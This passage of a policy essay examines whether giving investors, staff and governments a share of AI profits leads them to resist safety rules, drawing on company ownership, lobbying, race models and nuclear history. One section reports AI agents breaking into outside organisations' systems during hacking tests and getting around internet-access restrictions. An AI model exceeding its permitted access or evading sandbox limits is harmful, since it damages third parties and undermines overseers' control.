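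Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, own far more. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* estimated just before the sale that they would hold about 14.7% and 13.7% of Anthropic afterwards. Like Microsoft, both sell computing power to the developer they part-own. Anthropic's prospectus lists contracts worth roughly $637 billion in total with Google, Amazon, Microsoft and four other suppliers, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026). A rule that limited the size of training runs would therefore cost the cloud companies sales as well as share value. The prospectus also assigns 5% of Anthropic's shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, the same percentage that OpenAI discussed giving to the US government.

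Each of Anthropic's seven founders has between 241 and 246 million shares, counting some options, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. At the closing price on the first day of trading, each holding was worth more than $23 billion, so a safety rule that lowered Anthropic's value by 10% would cost each founder over $2 billion. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, wrote in January 2026 that all seven had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. The pledge weakens their personal motive to resist such a rule, although people can also be reluctant to lose money they plan to donate.

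OpenAI has not yet sold shares to the public. In September it ruled out doing so in 2026, and Sam Altman cited safety risks (The National, *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks*, 2026). He called it an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, 2026). By November its president, Greg Brockman, thought it would be ready in 2027 (The Standard, *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027, now counts majority of sales*, 2026). While OpenAI stays private, it has no daily share price, which would show within minutes what investors thought of a delayed model. But it still seeks money from private investors, who presumably care about delays too.

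### The bodies that can put safety first

Both companies have a body that can, in principle, put the public interest ahead of the owners' profit. At OpenAI this body is the Foundation, which controls the company, according to OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone*. But the Foundation is also one of the largest owners. Its shares and rights to shares were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025 (EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026)). A rule that took 10% off OpenAI's value would have cost the Foundation almost $17 billion, about 400 times what it gave in grants that year.

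Part of this stake pays off only if OpenAI does very well. The Foundation holds a warrant that gives it more shares if OpenAI's share price has passed a set level after 15 years, and the number of shares grows with the price. If the price collapses, the warrant's value falls to zero but no further, so a strategy that might either multiply OpenAI's value or ruin the company would make the warrant more valuable.

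The OpenAI Foundation's directors could also oppose a costly rule for unselfish reasons. The Foundation's priorities include research on diseases and reducing the harms of AI, according to the New York Times report in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). A rule that shrank its endowment would leave less money for both. All the directors except Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who heads the safety committee, also sit on the company's board. An agreement with California's attorney general bars the head of that committee from the company's board.

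Anthropic's equivalent is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial interest in the company. The Trust holds a special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. The founders hold another special share, with 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to shareholders. Strategic partners mostly hold non-voting shares, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

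| Holder | Share of the company | Power |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | About 26% of OpenAI in October 2025, plus the warrant | Controls the company |
| Microsoft | 24% of OpenAI in September 2026 | Minority owner |
| OpenAI's staff and other investors | 47% in October 2025 | Minority owners |
| Amazon and Alphabet | About 28% of Anthropic between them | Few or no votes |
| Anthropic's founders | About 9% | 50.1% of most shareholder votes |
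| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Nothing | Elects most of Anthropic's board |

The Trust has much less to gain from profits than the OpenAI Foundation does, but the blogger thezvi concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. The people who could override a costly safety decision are therefore among those who would lose the most money from it. If fewer than three founders remained in the group that holds the founders' special share, the special shares of the founders and employees would disappear after a 450-day transition, which would make the Trust much stronger.

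The founders' votes can also protect safety, because they prevent Amazon, Alphabet and the new public shareholders from forcing Anthropic to release a model early, however much money a delay costs those shareholders. Whether this makes the company safer depends almost entirely on what its seven wealthy founders want.

### The attempt to remove Sam Altman

Owners and staff can have a lot of power over a company without any votes, as they did at OpenAI in 2023. On 17 November, OpenAI's earlier board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board controlled the company on behalf of the nonprofit, and its outside directors owned no shares. Investors pressed for Altman's return, and Microsoft offered jobs to him and any staff who wanted to follow. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Altman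 returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

When Altman was dismissed, the investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of OpenAI employees' shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. His dismissal put the sale in doubt, so an employee with $2 million of shares to sell had an obvious reason to want him back. The sale went ahead a few months later.

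Money may not have been the main reason for the letter, though. The board had given staff almost no explanation, many of them admired Altman, and it must have been uncomfortable not to sign when nearly everyone else had. It is also unclear whether they were resisting a safety constraint. A 2024 review by the law firm WilmerHale found that the directors had lost trust in Altman and had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. But Helen Toner, one of those directors, later said that he had misinformed the board several times about the company's safety processes.

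The crisis is therefore weak evidence that a financial stake turns staff against safety. It is better evidence of their influence, the fourth premise of the argument. The directors could legally dismiss Altman, but they couldn't keep the company running if the people who built its models left.

### Investors, staff and California's SB 1047

A clearer dispute over a safety rule came in 2024, when California's legislature passed SB 1047. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to follow a written safety plan, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down. If a model caused mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage, the state could have sued its developer.

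Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that owns shares in OpenAI, campaigned against the bill, as did the start-up investor Y Combinator. They argued that it would hurt small companies and discourage developers from publishing their models. OpenAI also opposed it and wanted the federal government to write such rules. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who owned a competing AI company, supported the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

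The investors behaved much as the objection to profit-sharing predicts, but many employees did not. More than a hundred current and former staff of leading AI companies urged Newsom to sign the bill, though many of them presumably held shares in companies it would have burdened. They may have differed from the investors because they worked closely with the models and had formed their own view of the danger. Those who signed the letter were also self-selected, and colleagues who disliked the bill had no need to write one because their employers were already lobbying against it.

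OpenAI and Anthropic have since backed some state laws. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in 2025, and both companies supported New York's RAISE Act at the end of that year. These laws mostly require large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. They cost much less than a compulsory delay would, so a company that cared only about profit might accept them, hoping to avoid something stricter.

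Investors then spent heavily on the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, a political committee that wants one national AI law instead of many state ones, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its largest donors included Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, who gave his own money rather than OpenAI's. The committee's first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Meta set aside about $65 million for its own committees to spend on state elections.

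Anthropic, whose owners also stand to lose from strict rules, gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards, so a stake in AI profits evidently doesn't determine which side a company funds. But known spending against strict state rules was several times larger. The win rate of the candidates backed by that spending is a poor measure of its influence, because committees tend to back likely winners and their advertisements are often about other subjects. The spending may have a greater effect by frightening legislators who are never targeted than by changing election results.

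### A broken promise and some real pauses

In February 2026, Anthropic removed from its safety policy a pledge to stop training more capable models if it couldn't make them safe enough. Under the new version, the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It argued that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would set the pace of AI development.

A company that wanted to protect its profits would have made the same change, but so might one that sincerely believed the argument. Anthropic's statements to investors don't settle which motive it had. According to thezvi, Anthropic makes clear in its prospectus that it will admit outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does, and it plays down how much it would sacrifice for safety. But on the day the shares began trading, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to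 ensure new models were safe, writing, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Both statements could be true only if Anthropic never has to choose between safety and keeping up with its competitors.

Both companies did stop some work in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. After Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, it stopped outside hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training for several weeks. In September, after another agent got around restrictions on internet access, OpenAI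 announced a broader pause for its most capable models.

The Wall Street Journal reported in September that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in tests. At the end of November, OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion, the same as two months earlier, and its performance that quarter was nearly 20% below its own projections, according to EconoTimes. Shelving the model may have contributed to this, but so may competition.

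These decisions cost money and no law required them. But two weeks is short compared with the six months of testing in the earlier examples. Some of the restraint was also good business, since few companies would pay for a model that might attack somebody else's computers. The pauses are thus consistent with developers investing in safety only as far as customers will pay for it.

In July more than 1,100 staff of AI companies went further than their employers by signing *Pacing the Frontier*, a call to slow development that would probably reduce the value of their shares if it succeeded. They were a minority of the many thousands of people who work for the large developers. By contrast, almost everyone at OpenAI signed the 2023 letter to bring back Altman, whose return would have protected the share sale. This difference would be expected if money influenced who signed, but it is also easier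 to agree on a chief executive than on the future of AI.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September after three years training models there and at OpenAI. NDTV reported that he left before he fully owned his shares. He accused the industry of "gambling with our lives", and Sharma and Monalisa note in an opinion article for The Indian Express that some researchers still at Anthropic publicly repeated parts of his warning. His case also suggests a problem with judging the effect of shares by the views of current staff, because the most worried employees may leave. Those who remain will then look more content with the company than the people it originally hired.

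### Why would an AI company ask for regulation?

Amodei has gone beyond pausing and asked for binding rules like those for aircraft and medicines. In September he urged the industry to slow down, arguing that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger (Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). Altman agreed that the industry should control its pace. These requests could come from real concern or from less flattering motives.

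Fear of liability is one possible explanation. Moran reports that a coalition of advocacy groups is suing Anthropic and other developers for knowingly building models that could cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a catastrophe could cause more damage than it could insure against. Limited liability protects shareholders from the largest losses, but a few billion dollars in damages would still hurt them. Fear of liability explains quite well why the pauses came after the break-ins and not before, but it explains the staff letter badly, because a lawsuit against a company seldom reaches its ordinary employees.

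Another possibility is that the companies want rules that burden their rivals. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports the views of Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute Europe, which campaigns against monopolies. He thinks many of the companies' fears are sincere, but he also thinks they have little protection from competitors and doesn't want them to form a "safety cartel". Mozilla estimated in September that the best openly published models, many of them Chinese and much cheaper, were only about four months behind the leading American ones. Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, finds the timing of the calls to slow down "very suspicious", though she too thinks the companies have real worries about safety.

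Von Thun's suspicion fits some of the evidence much better than the rest. OpenAI and Anthropic have both warned American officials about Chinese open models, and restrictions on those models would bring both companies customers. A general slowdown could also help whichever company was ahead when it began. But OpenAI stopped its own training while its rivals could carry on, and it left customers for them to win when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. A company that only wanted to hurt competitors would not have done either.

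A company may also ask for regulation to choose a mild regulator. The Los Angeles Times column *Of course the government should regulate AI* argues that the industry welcomes only rules of its own design. OpenAI wants the main overseer to be a federal centre, and nearly every AI company has joined a consortium run by that centre's parent agency. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September calls for internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee, but no government oversight. Altman told Politico that he favoured a "lighter touch" because he thought the world should accept some bad things in return for the benefits of AI. This is roughly what a shareholder would want, although many people without shares agree.

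The best test of these explanations would be a strict rule that applied equally to every developer and cost them all a lot. A company worried about AI's risks would support it, while one that wanted an advantage or a lenient regulator would not. SB 1047 came closest to such a rule, and OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about it.

### When developers and their customers split the revenue

Companies that share revenue may also want regulation because they can't trust each other. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI and a specialist that adapts it, for example to answer patients' questions. The two companies first agree how to split the revenue. The developer then chooses how safe to make the model, and the specialist can make it safer. Customers pay more for a safer product, but each further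 improvement costs more than the last.

Suppose that each unit of safety brings in $100 million, which the two companies split equally, and that adding x units costs a company $100 million times x². The table applies the model's formulas to four possible laws.

| Law | Safety the developer adds | Safety the specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
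| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | $18.8m | $18.8m |
| Specialist's product must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | $24.5m | $0.5m |
| Specialist's product must reach 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1 | $41.4m | $0 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and specialist 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | $25m | $25m |

With no law, the final product has a safety level of 0.50. A law that requires the specialist to reach 0.49 makes the product less safe, even though the product already exceeded that level. The developer now knows that the specialist must reach 0.49 in any case, so it stops spending on safety and keeps its half of the revenue. The specialist does all the safety work, barely breaks even, and stops at the legal minimum.

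Laufer and colleagues prove that, in this form of the model, there is always some weak rule on specialists alone that has this effect, as long as both companies share the revenue. The damage is greater when the developer takes a larger share.

A law that binds both companies can double the safety of the product and raise both profits. A promise between them wouldn't achieve this, because once the developer had brought its model to 0.5, the specialist would earn $31 million by adding only 0.25, compared with $25 million by keeping its word. Expecting to be left with $12.5 million, the developer would invest less in the first place. Both companies have a reason to ask for the law because it makes the promise believable.

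Competing developers face a similar problem, although the model doesn't include them. Each might be willing to slow down if the others did too, but not to go first. That would explain how Anthropic could have been sincere both in February, when it dropped its own pledge to pause, and in September, when it called for an industry-wide slowdown.

Developers also have a less admirable reason to favour regulation. In the table, the developer earns most when a strict law applies only to the specialist. In practice, a specialist that expected to earn nothing would demand a larger share of the revenue or give up, but a developer would still have reason to prefer duties on its customers to duties on itself. OpenAI now makes most of its sales to businesses, some of which build products on its models. Andreessen Horowitz has long argued that governments should regulate how people use AI, not how companies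 develop it. This position would suit a developer's owners, whatever its other merits.

These results depend on when the companies agree on a price. Laufer and colleagues assume they settle the split before anyone invests, so a developer that neglects safety keeps the same percentage. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, the developer invests first and its customers then bargain over the fee, so they can pay less for a model likely to embarrass them. The backfiring effect does not occur in that analysis, although a strict standard might drive the developer out of the market. Neither analysis includes a disaster that harms people who never bought the product.

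## Can sharing benefits make safety agreements easier to reach?

AI developers may be willing to slow down if their rivals do, but they need a reason to trust one another. A law can give them one, but no single government can bind both American and Chinese companies. Sharing the profits might help where a law can't. A developer that will receive part of a rival's profits loses less by coming second, so it has less reason to skip safety tests to come first. If this effect is strong, profit-sharing could make AI safer even though it also gives some recipients a reason to resist regulation.

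### A race between two companies

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

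A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. When e is 1, losing the race is as bad as a disaster, and when e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins. Even companies with no hostility toward each other have an enmity of 1 if the winner takes everything.

If nobody knows how capable any team is, each of n teams chooses the safety level

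s = μ / (e × n)

or full safety if the formula gives more than 1.

Suppose two companies race for a profit of $100 billion, the loser gets nothing, and μ is 1. Enmity is then 1, each company chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Neither company gains by changing its choice. If one lowered its safety by a percentage point, its chance of winning would rise by about a point. That would be worth $0.5 billion, because the winner avoids disaster and collects the $100 billion only half the time. But its own AI would also be a point more likely to fail, which would cost it $0.5 billion because it wins half the time.

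Now suppose both companies promise in advance that the winner will pay the loser $25 billion. The winner keeps $75 billion, and the $50 billion gap between winning and losing is two-thirds of that, so enmity falls to 0.67. Both companies raise their safety to 0.75, which halves the chance of disaster to 25%. If the winner had to pay a third of the profit, both would choose full safety. The $25 billion promise also raises each company's expected profit from $25 billion to $37.5 billion, because a disaster is less likely to wipe out the profit.

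Learning more about rivals can undo this improvement. When all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, so a leader with a narrow lead takes few precautions. In the two-company example, this knowledge raises the average chance of disaster without sharing from 50% to 67%, and the $25 billion payment lowers it only to 52%. An agreement that shared profits but required companies to report their progress could therefore leave the race about as dangerous as before.

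Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, use the same model to study a race in which the winner gives part of its prize to good causes instead of to the loser. To the extent that the companies care about those causes, the donation benefits them equally whoever wins, so they compete only for the rest of the prize. Suppose a leader would choose a safety level of 0.5 without the clause and values a donated dollar at 60 cents. By their formulas, a pledge of 62.5% of the prize would lead it to choose full safety. On a prize of $100 billion, it would keep $37.5 billion and value its donations at another $37.5 billion, for a total of $75 billion. Without the clause, it could expect only $50 billion, because there would be a disaster half the time.

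Companies gain most from signing when the race is most dangerous, and a leader that is already fully safe gains nothing. The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs. The winner then has to keep its promise, even if its AI has made it powerful enough to ignore a court.

Both analyses leave out lawmakers. The charities in the windfall model have no influence over regulation, and there is no rule for them to block. The models give good reason to expect that sharing would reduce rivalry, but they do not refute the objection that those who share the profits would resist costly safety rules.

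### When a rival catches up

Sharing technology can have a different effect from sharing profits, because it changes how likely each side is to win. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn about a dangerous technology over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy a version it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. The most powerful version gives the state a better chance of winning the race but is also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states.

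Whether it is safer for the weaker state to catch up depends on how hostile the two states are and how far behind the weaker one is. A state that is far behind, or that could accept its rival's victory, tends to wait. Catching up raises the danger in this case, because the state then has a real chance of winning and may start taking risks. But a state that dreads losing and is only a little behind will already be cutting corners on safety, and catching up makes it more careful.

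Some evidence suggests that people behave like the second kind of state. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. Participants also responded to their opponent's choice in the previous round. They had far less to lose than a government or an AI company, so the experiment is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

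The effect of enmity is simpler, because in Stafford and colleagues' model more enmity never makes the race safer. Sharing profits should reduce enmity, so it looks like a better first step than sharing technology. The two could even work against each other, because shared technology might tempt a weaker state back into the race after shared profits had made it willing to wait.

Sharing safety research can backfire in a similar way, though large improvements in safety still help. In one of the paper's examples with fairly low enmity, a state that is behind does not deploy the most powerful version of its AI if the risk of disaster from doing so is slightly above 17%. If better safety methods bring that risk slightly below 17%, the state deploys it, and the overall chance of disaster goes up.

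### Paying for restraint

A leading state could also offer another state benefits, such as money, in return for a promise to stay out of the race. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, find that a deal based on money can collapse. As the leader pulls ahead, the other state becomes less able to compete, and the leader eventually has no reason to keep paying. The other state expects this, so it refuses the deal at the start. Paying everything in advance doesn't help, because the recipient can take the money and keep racing.

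Sharing some of the leader's discoveries can solve this problem. The other state stays the same distance behind, so it can always threaten to resume the race if the leader stops sharing. In one example, the deal works only when the states are two discoveries apart. When they are one apart, the weaker state would rather try to win, and when they are three or more apart, the leader would rather race than share. Some of these agreements survive even when one side can't check what the other is doing. In some cases, sharing money works when sharing technology does not. But the sharing that sustains these deals often gives the recipient no stake in AI profits.

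Several proposals for AI would combine benefits with safety rules. One is "Chips for Peace", by Cullen O'Keefe, who also worked on the Windfall Clause. *Sharing the AI Windfall* describes a plan in which a group of countries, probably led by the United States, would regulate AI at home and stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. Members would share benefits to "compensate for the burdens associated with regulation", such as growth lost by delaying new models.

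The essay argues that benefits alone would probably not persuade a major rival such as China to stop building the most advanced systems. China might fear that the United States would break the agreement once it had a decisive advantage. The United States might have to share power as well, for example by giving other countries a say in how it uses its best models. Even that promise might not be believable if advanced AI made the United States strong enough to break it without consequences.

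Another way to reward regulation is to make access to trade depend on it. In 2023 Robert Trager and others proposed an international organisation that would certify countries whose AI regulation met a common standard. Members could refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and refuse to sell them specialised chips. Countries would have a strong reason to join and to keep their rules strict enough to stay in. But members with large AI industries would have a reason to argue for a low standard.

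Refusing to trade is a punishment, and punishment has drawbacks. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models developers that can either take precautions or go faster without them. If skipping precautions doubles a developer's speed and carries a 50–83% risk of disaster, careless developers do better than careful ones but leave the public worse off. Careful developers can slow careless ones down, perhaps by refusing to work with them, or help other careful developers by sharing staff and knowledge.

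Rewarding safety and punishing carelessness can both make safe behaviour spread. But punishment, unlike rewards, can also hold back development that was worth its risks. However, a disaster in this model ruins only the developer that took the risk. The case for punishing carelessness is stronger when bystanders would suffer too.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Auditors would examine the model, its security and how the developer manages risk. A network of national AI safety institutes could pause development if the danger was unacceptable. Other proposals reviewed in the paper set the threshold anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ calculations, so some would cover far more models than others.

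A pause would often rest on disputed evidence, because present tests can't certify that a model is safe. A government with a large share of AI profits might prefer the more reassuring experts and pressure its own institute. A government afraid of losing the race might do the same. A share of its rival's profits could make the second government more willing to accept a pause, but a larger share could make the first less willing.

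### The nuclear bargain

Governments have already tried trading technology for restraint. In December 1953 President Eisenhower announced Atoms for Peace, a plan to share civilian nuclear technology. The United States then supplied research reactors, fuel and training to dozens of countries that promised to use them peacefully. In 1974 India set off its first nuclear explosion, using plutonium made in a reactor from Canada with heavy water from the United States. India had promised to use both the reactor and the heavy water only for peaceful purposes, and it described the explosion as peaceful.

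The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 required more in return. The United States and the Soviet Union had at first planned only to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. According to Stafford and Trager, countries without the bomb objected to a treaty that divided the world permanently into two classes. Some of them could have built one within a decade, so the superpowers needed their agreement. The final text gave these countries a right to take part in the "fullest possible exchange" of peaceful nuclear technology. The nuclear powers also promised to disarm eventually but set no date. The other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency.

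The countries that hoped to benefit from nuclear power also won a limit on those inspections, which had to "avoid hampering the economic or technological development" of members. This fits the objection to profit-sharing, since countries with an interest in an industry weakened the means of policing it. But without this concession, some of them might have refused to sign and might then have had no inspections at all.

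Kennedy warned in 1963 that many more countries might soon have nuclear weapons. Only nine have them today, though about 40 are thought capable of building them. Access to civilian nuclear technology was one reason countries joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but many also had an ally that promised to protect them with its own nuclear weapons. The researcher Dane Swango doubts that the treaty was a trade of technology for restraint. He argues that the United States didn't consider itself committed to helping members when it ratified the treaty, and that it was willing to help some countries that stayed outside.

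Some studies reviewed by Stafford and Trager find that countries given civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek nuclear weapons and eventually get them. One of these studies also finds that countries that joined the treaty were less likely to start a weapons programme. After India's nuclear explosion, most suppliers began to require recipients to join non-proliferation agreements, which persuaded some countries to join. The evidence is therefore better for making help conditional on accepting restrictions than for the earlier policy of sharing in return for a promise.

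The nuclear case is less encouraging for sharing AI profits than it looks. Countries that gave up nuclear weapons lost no share of income from selling them, and they could still benefit from reactors. But the same AI model may earn most of a company's profits and pose most of the danger, so a rule that restrains it would cut payments to everyone who shares in those profits.

### When sharing helps and when it hurts

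Both effects can appear in the same race. This example adds a country with no AI company of its own to the two companies from the first example. An international rule would make both companies 95% safe, but the delay would cut the winner's profit from $100 billion to $60 billion. The rule needs this country's vote. A disaster would do $200 billion of damage worldwide, including $10 billion in that country.

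| Division of $100bn between winner, other company and country | Risk of disaster without the rule | Country's expected income without and with the rule | Expected damage to the country that the rule prevents | Country's vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100bn, 0, 0 | 50% | None | $4.5bn | For |
| $75bn, $25bn, 0 | 25% | None | $2bn | For |
| $80bn, 0, $20bn | 50% | $10bn and $11.4bn | $4.5bn | For |
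| $60bn, $20bn, $20bn | 25% | $15bn and $11.4bn | $2bn | Against |

If nobody can enforce the rule, sharing between the companies halves the risk, and the country's stake does no harm. If the rule is within reach, it matters a great deal who else gets a share. When only the companies share, the country votes for the rule and the risk falls to 5%. When the country also receives 20%, it would lose $3.6 billion of income to avoid $2 billion of damage, so it votes against and the risk stays at 25%. The world as a whole would have avoided $40 billion of expected damage at a cost of $18 billion in expected profit. (If the country expected to suffer more than 9% of the damage instead of 5%, it would vote for the rule despite its stake.)

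A share of the profits can give the country a reason to support the rule. If it receives 20% while the companies are still racing for the rest, the rule raises its expected income, because a disaster would probably destroy the profits. Its share becomes a reason to vote against the rule only after the companies have made the race safer by sharing profits with each other.

Sharing also turns the companies against the rule. Without sharing, each expects $25 billion from the race and $28.5 billion under the rule, so both would welcome it. Once they have agreed to share, each expects $37.5 billion without the rule, and both would lobby against it. They no longer want the rule because sharing has already removed much of the danger to their own profits. Their stake in the industry hasn't grown, since each already had an even chance of winning the whole prize. This is a drawback of profit-sharing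 if the rule needs the companies' support to pass.

It is hard to measure how much of the danger comes from rivalry. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to estimate this for three AI developers during the period when AI goes from automating programming to surpassing human scientists. In the model, if the developers race, they get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If speed made no difference to who won the commercial prize, they would take 55 months and the chance would be 12%. Splitting the prize equally would have the same effect. A common rule chosen to maximise the developers' joint gains would lengthen the period to 69 months and lower the chance to 6%.

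On these figures, ending the rivalry would lower the chance of catastrophe by most of the amount a strict common rule could, and by much more than a weak one could. Under a weak rule, which could delay the developers by no more than 12 months, the chance would still be 47%. If only one of the three developers slowed to the pace the strict rule requires, and the others were free to respond, it would be 57%.

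In Gan's model, people who share AI profits want to go much more slowly, because a catastrophe would destroy everything they hope to gain. This also contradicts the simplest version of the objection, that sharing the profits will make people want to go faster.

The numbers depend heavily on assumptions, though. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a published scenario, then sets the strength of the rivalry so that the developers race at the assumed speed. If racing carried a 25% chance of catastrophe instead, ending the rivalry would lower it to about 10%, and a common rule would lower it to about 4%. The model also assumes that developers count only their own losses, so it can't show how they would vote on a rule against AI fraud or cyberattacks, which can do great damage to other people while the developers stay in business and keep sharing their profits.

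## How can benefits be shared without buying opposition to safety rules?

Sharing profits can calm a race between developers and still give a country a reason to vote against a safety rule. Whether it does depends partly on how the profits are shared. In the simple model, a stakeholder backs a rule when h × H > s × C, so a government can reduce opposition by giving recipients a smaller share of the profits (s) or making them bear more of the harm (h). It can also keep recipients away from the people who write the rules, or pay them only while they accept the rules.

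### Spreading the stake across the economy

Suppose a government wants $100 billion a year for its citizens. AI companies make $500 billion a year in profit, and all companies together make $4 trillion. The government could take 20% of AI profits or 2.5% of all profits. If a safety rule then lowers AI profits by 10%, the government loses $10 billion under the first tax but only $1.25 billion under the second. It may recover some of that $1.25 billion, because the second tax also collects from the banks and shops that the rule protects. The drawback of the second tax is that companies that had nothing to do with AI pay most of it.

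In an essay quoted in CPA Practice Advisor's *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested paying for a basic income "through taxes on relevant companies or raising the capital gains tax". A capital gains tax is broader, though it still brings in less when AI shares fall. A special tax on AI companies may also be easier to avoid. In a policy brief on taxing mines and oil, the International Growth Centre (2025) warns that special taxes on windfall profits need strong safeguards against avoidance. AI companies would probably need even closer monitoring, since software is easier to move abroad than a mine.

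Sanders and Schneier would tax what AI companies use or produce instead of their profits. They mention Senator Elizabeth Warren's proposed tax on the energy that data centres consume, and a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process. A six-month delay to a new model would barely reduce revenue from an energy tax, because the data centres would go on running older models. A limit on the size of training runs would reduce it much more. Revenue from a token tax would probably fall much more under the delay than under the limit, at least at first. A government could therefore choose a tax whose revenue would hardly fall under the safety rules it expects to need.

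The public AI models that Sanders and Schneier also propose would give citizens something useful whose value doesn't depend on private profits. But they concede that Apertus, their Swiss example, doesn't seriously compete with the best private models on performance. A public model that did compete could be as dangerous as a private one, and its government might be tempted to exempt it from safety rules.

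A public fund can reduce its stake in AI by selling AI shares and buying others. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) reports that Senator Sanders's bill would prohibit his fund from selling any shares. If that is right, the fund could never diversify. Investing only abroad, as Norway does with its oil money, would also keep an American fund out of American AI companies. For most other countries, investing abroad would give the fund a stake in those companies, because a fund that buys shares worldwide ends up owning part of Nvidia.

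Diversifying makes the fund worse at insuring workers against AI, which is why Dennis and colleagues like the idea of a fund that owns AI shares. Suppose AI shares triple in value while other shares stay the same. A fund that holds only AI shares can raise its yearly payment from $1,000 to $3,000, while one with a tenth of its money in AI can raise it only to $1,200. If a safety rule lowers AI shares by 10%, the first fund's payment falls by $100 and the second's by $10. Diversifying has removed nine-tenths of the motive to oppose the rule and nine-tenths of the insurance. (The second fund would do better than this if AI also made other companies more profitable.)

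### Smoothing payments and banning loans

A fund can also base its payments on its average value over several years. With a five-year average, a rule that permanently lowers the fund's value by 10% cuts a $1,000 payment by $20 in the first year, $40 in the second and $100 from the fifth. Voters would lose little while the rule was new and easiest to repeal. The fund's managers would still see the whole fall at once. Averaging would also drain the fund faster after a crash. If the fund's value halved, it would have to pay out 9% of what remained in the first year instead of 5%.

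Borrowing against the payments makes a government much more sensitive to a safety rule. Suppose it receives $350 billion a year from a fund and owes $300 billion of that to lenders. A rule that lowers the income by 10% leaves it $15 billion to spend instead of $50 billion, a cut of 70%. The lenders would also have a reason to oppose the rule. A ban on borrowing prevents this, but it also stops the government from helping workers who lose their jobs before the fund has grown.

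A later legislature can repeal either safeguard. According to the Hoover Institution, the US Social Security Act of 1935 planned a large reserve to pay for pensions, but Congress had largely abandoned the plan within four years. Canada has made its public pension fund harder to raid by requiring broad agreement between the federal government and the provinces to change its governing law. The same protection would also make a badly designed AI fund hard to correct.

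### Separating the fund from the regulator

Kalash wants a separate fund to hold any publicly owned shares in AI companies, so that no ministry that regulates or buys AI also owns part of the industry. The fund would have capped or suspended voting rights. It would either have no board seats or give them to independent people with a narrow financial mandate. Companies would not get protection from safety rules or a promise of a rescue in return for the shares.

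This would make it harder for the fund's managers to influence a regulator. It would do much less to address the legislature's conflict of interest, because the legislature both spends the money and writes the law. Splitting up the Minerals Management Service had the same weakness, since Congress wanted offshore oil regardless of which office inspected the rigs.

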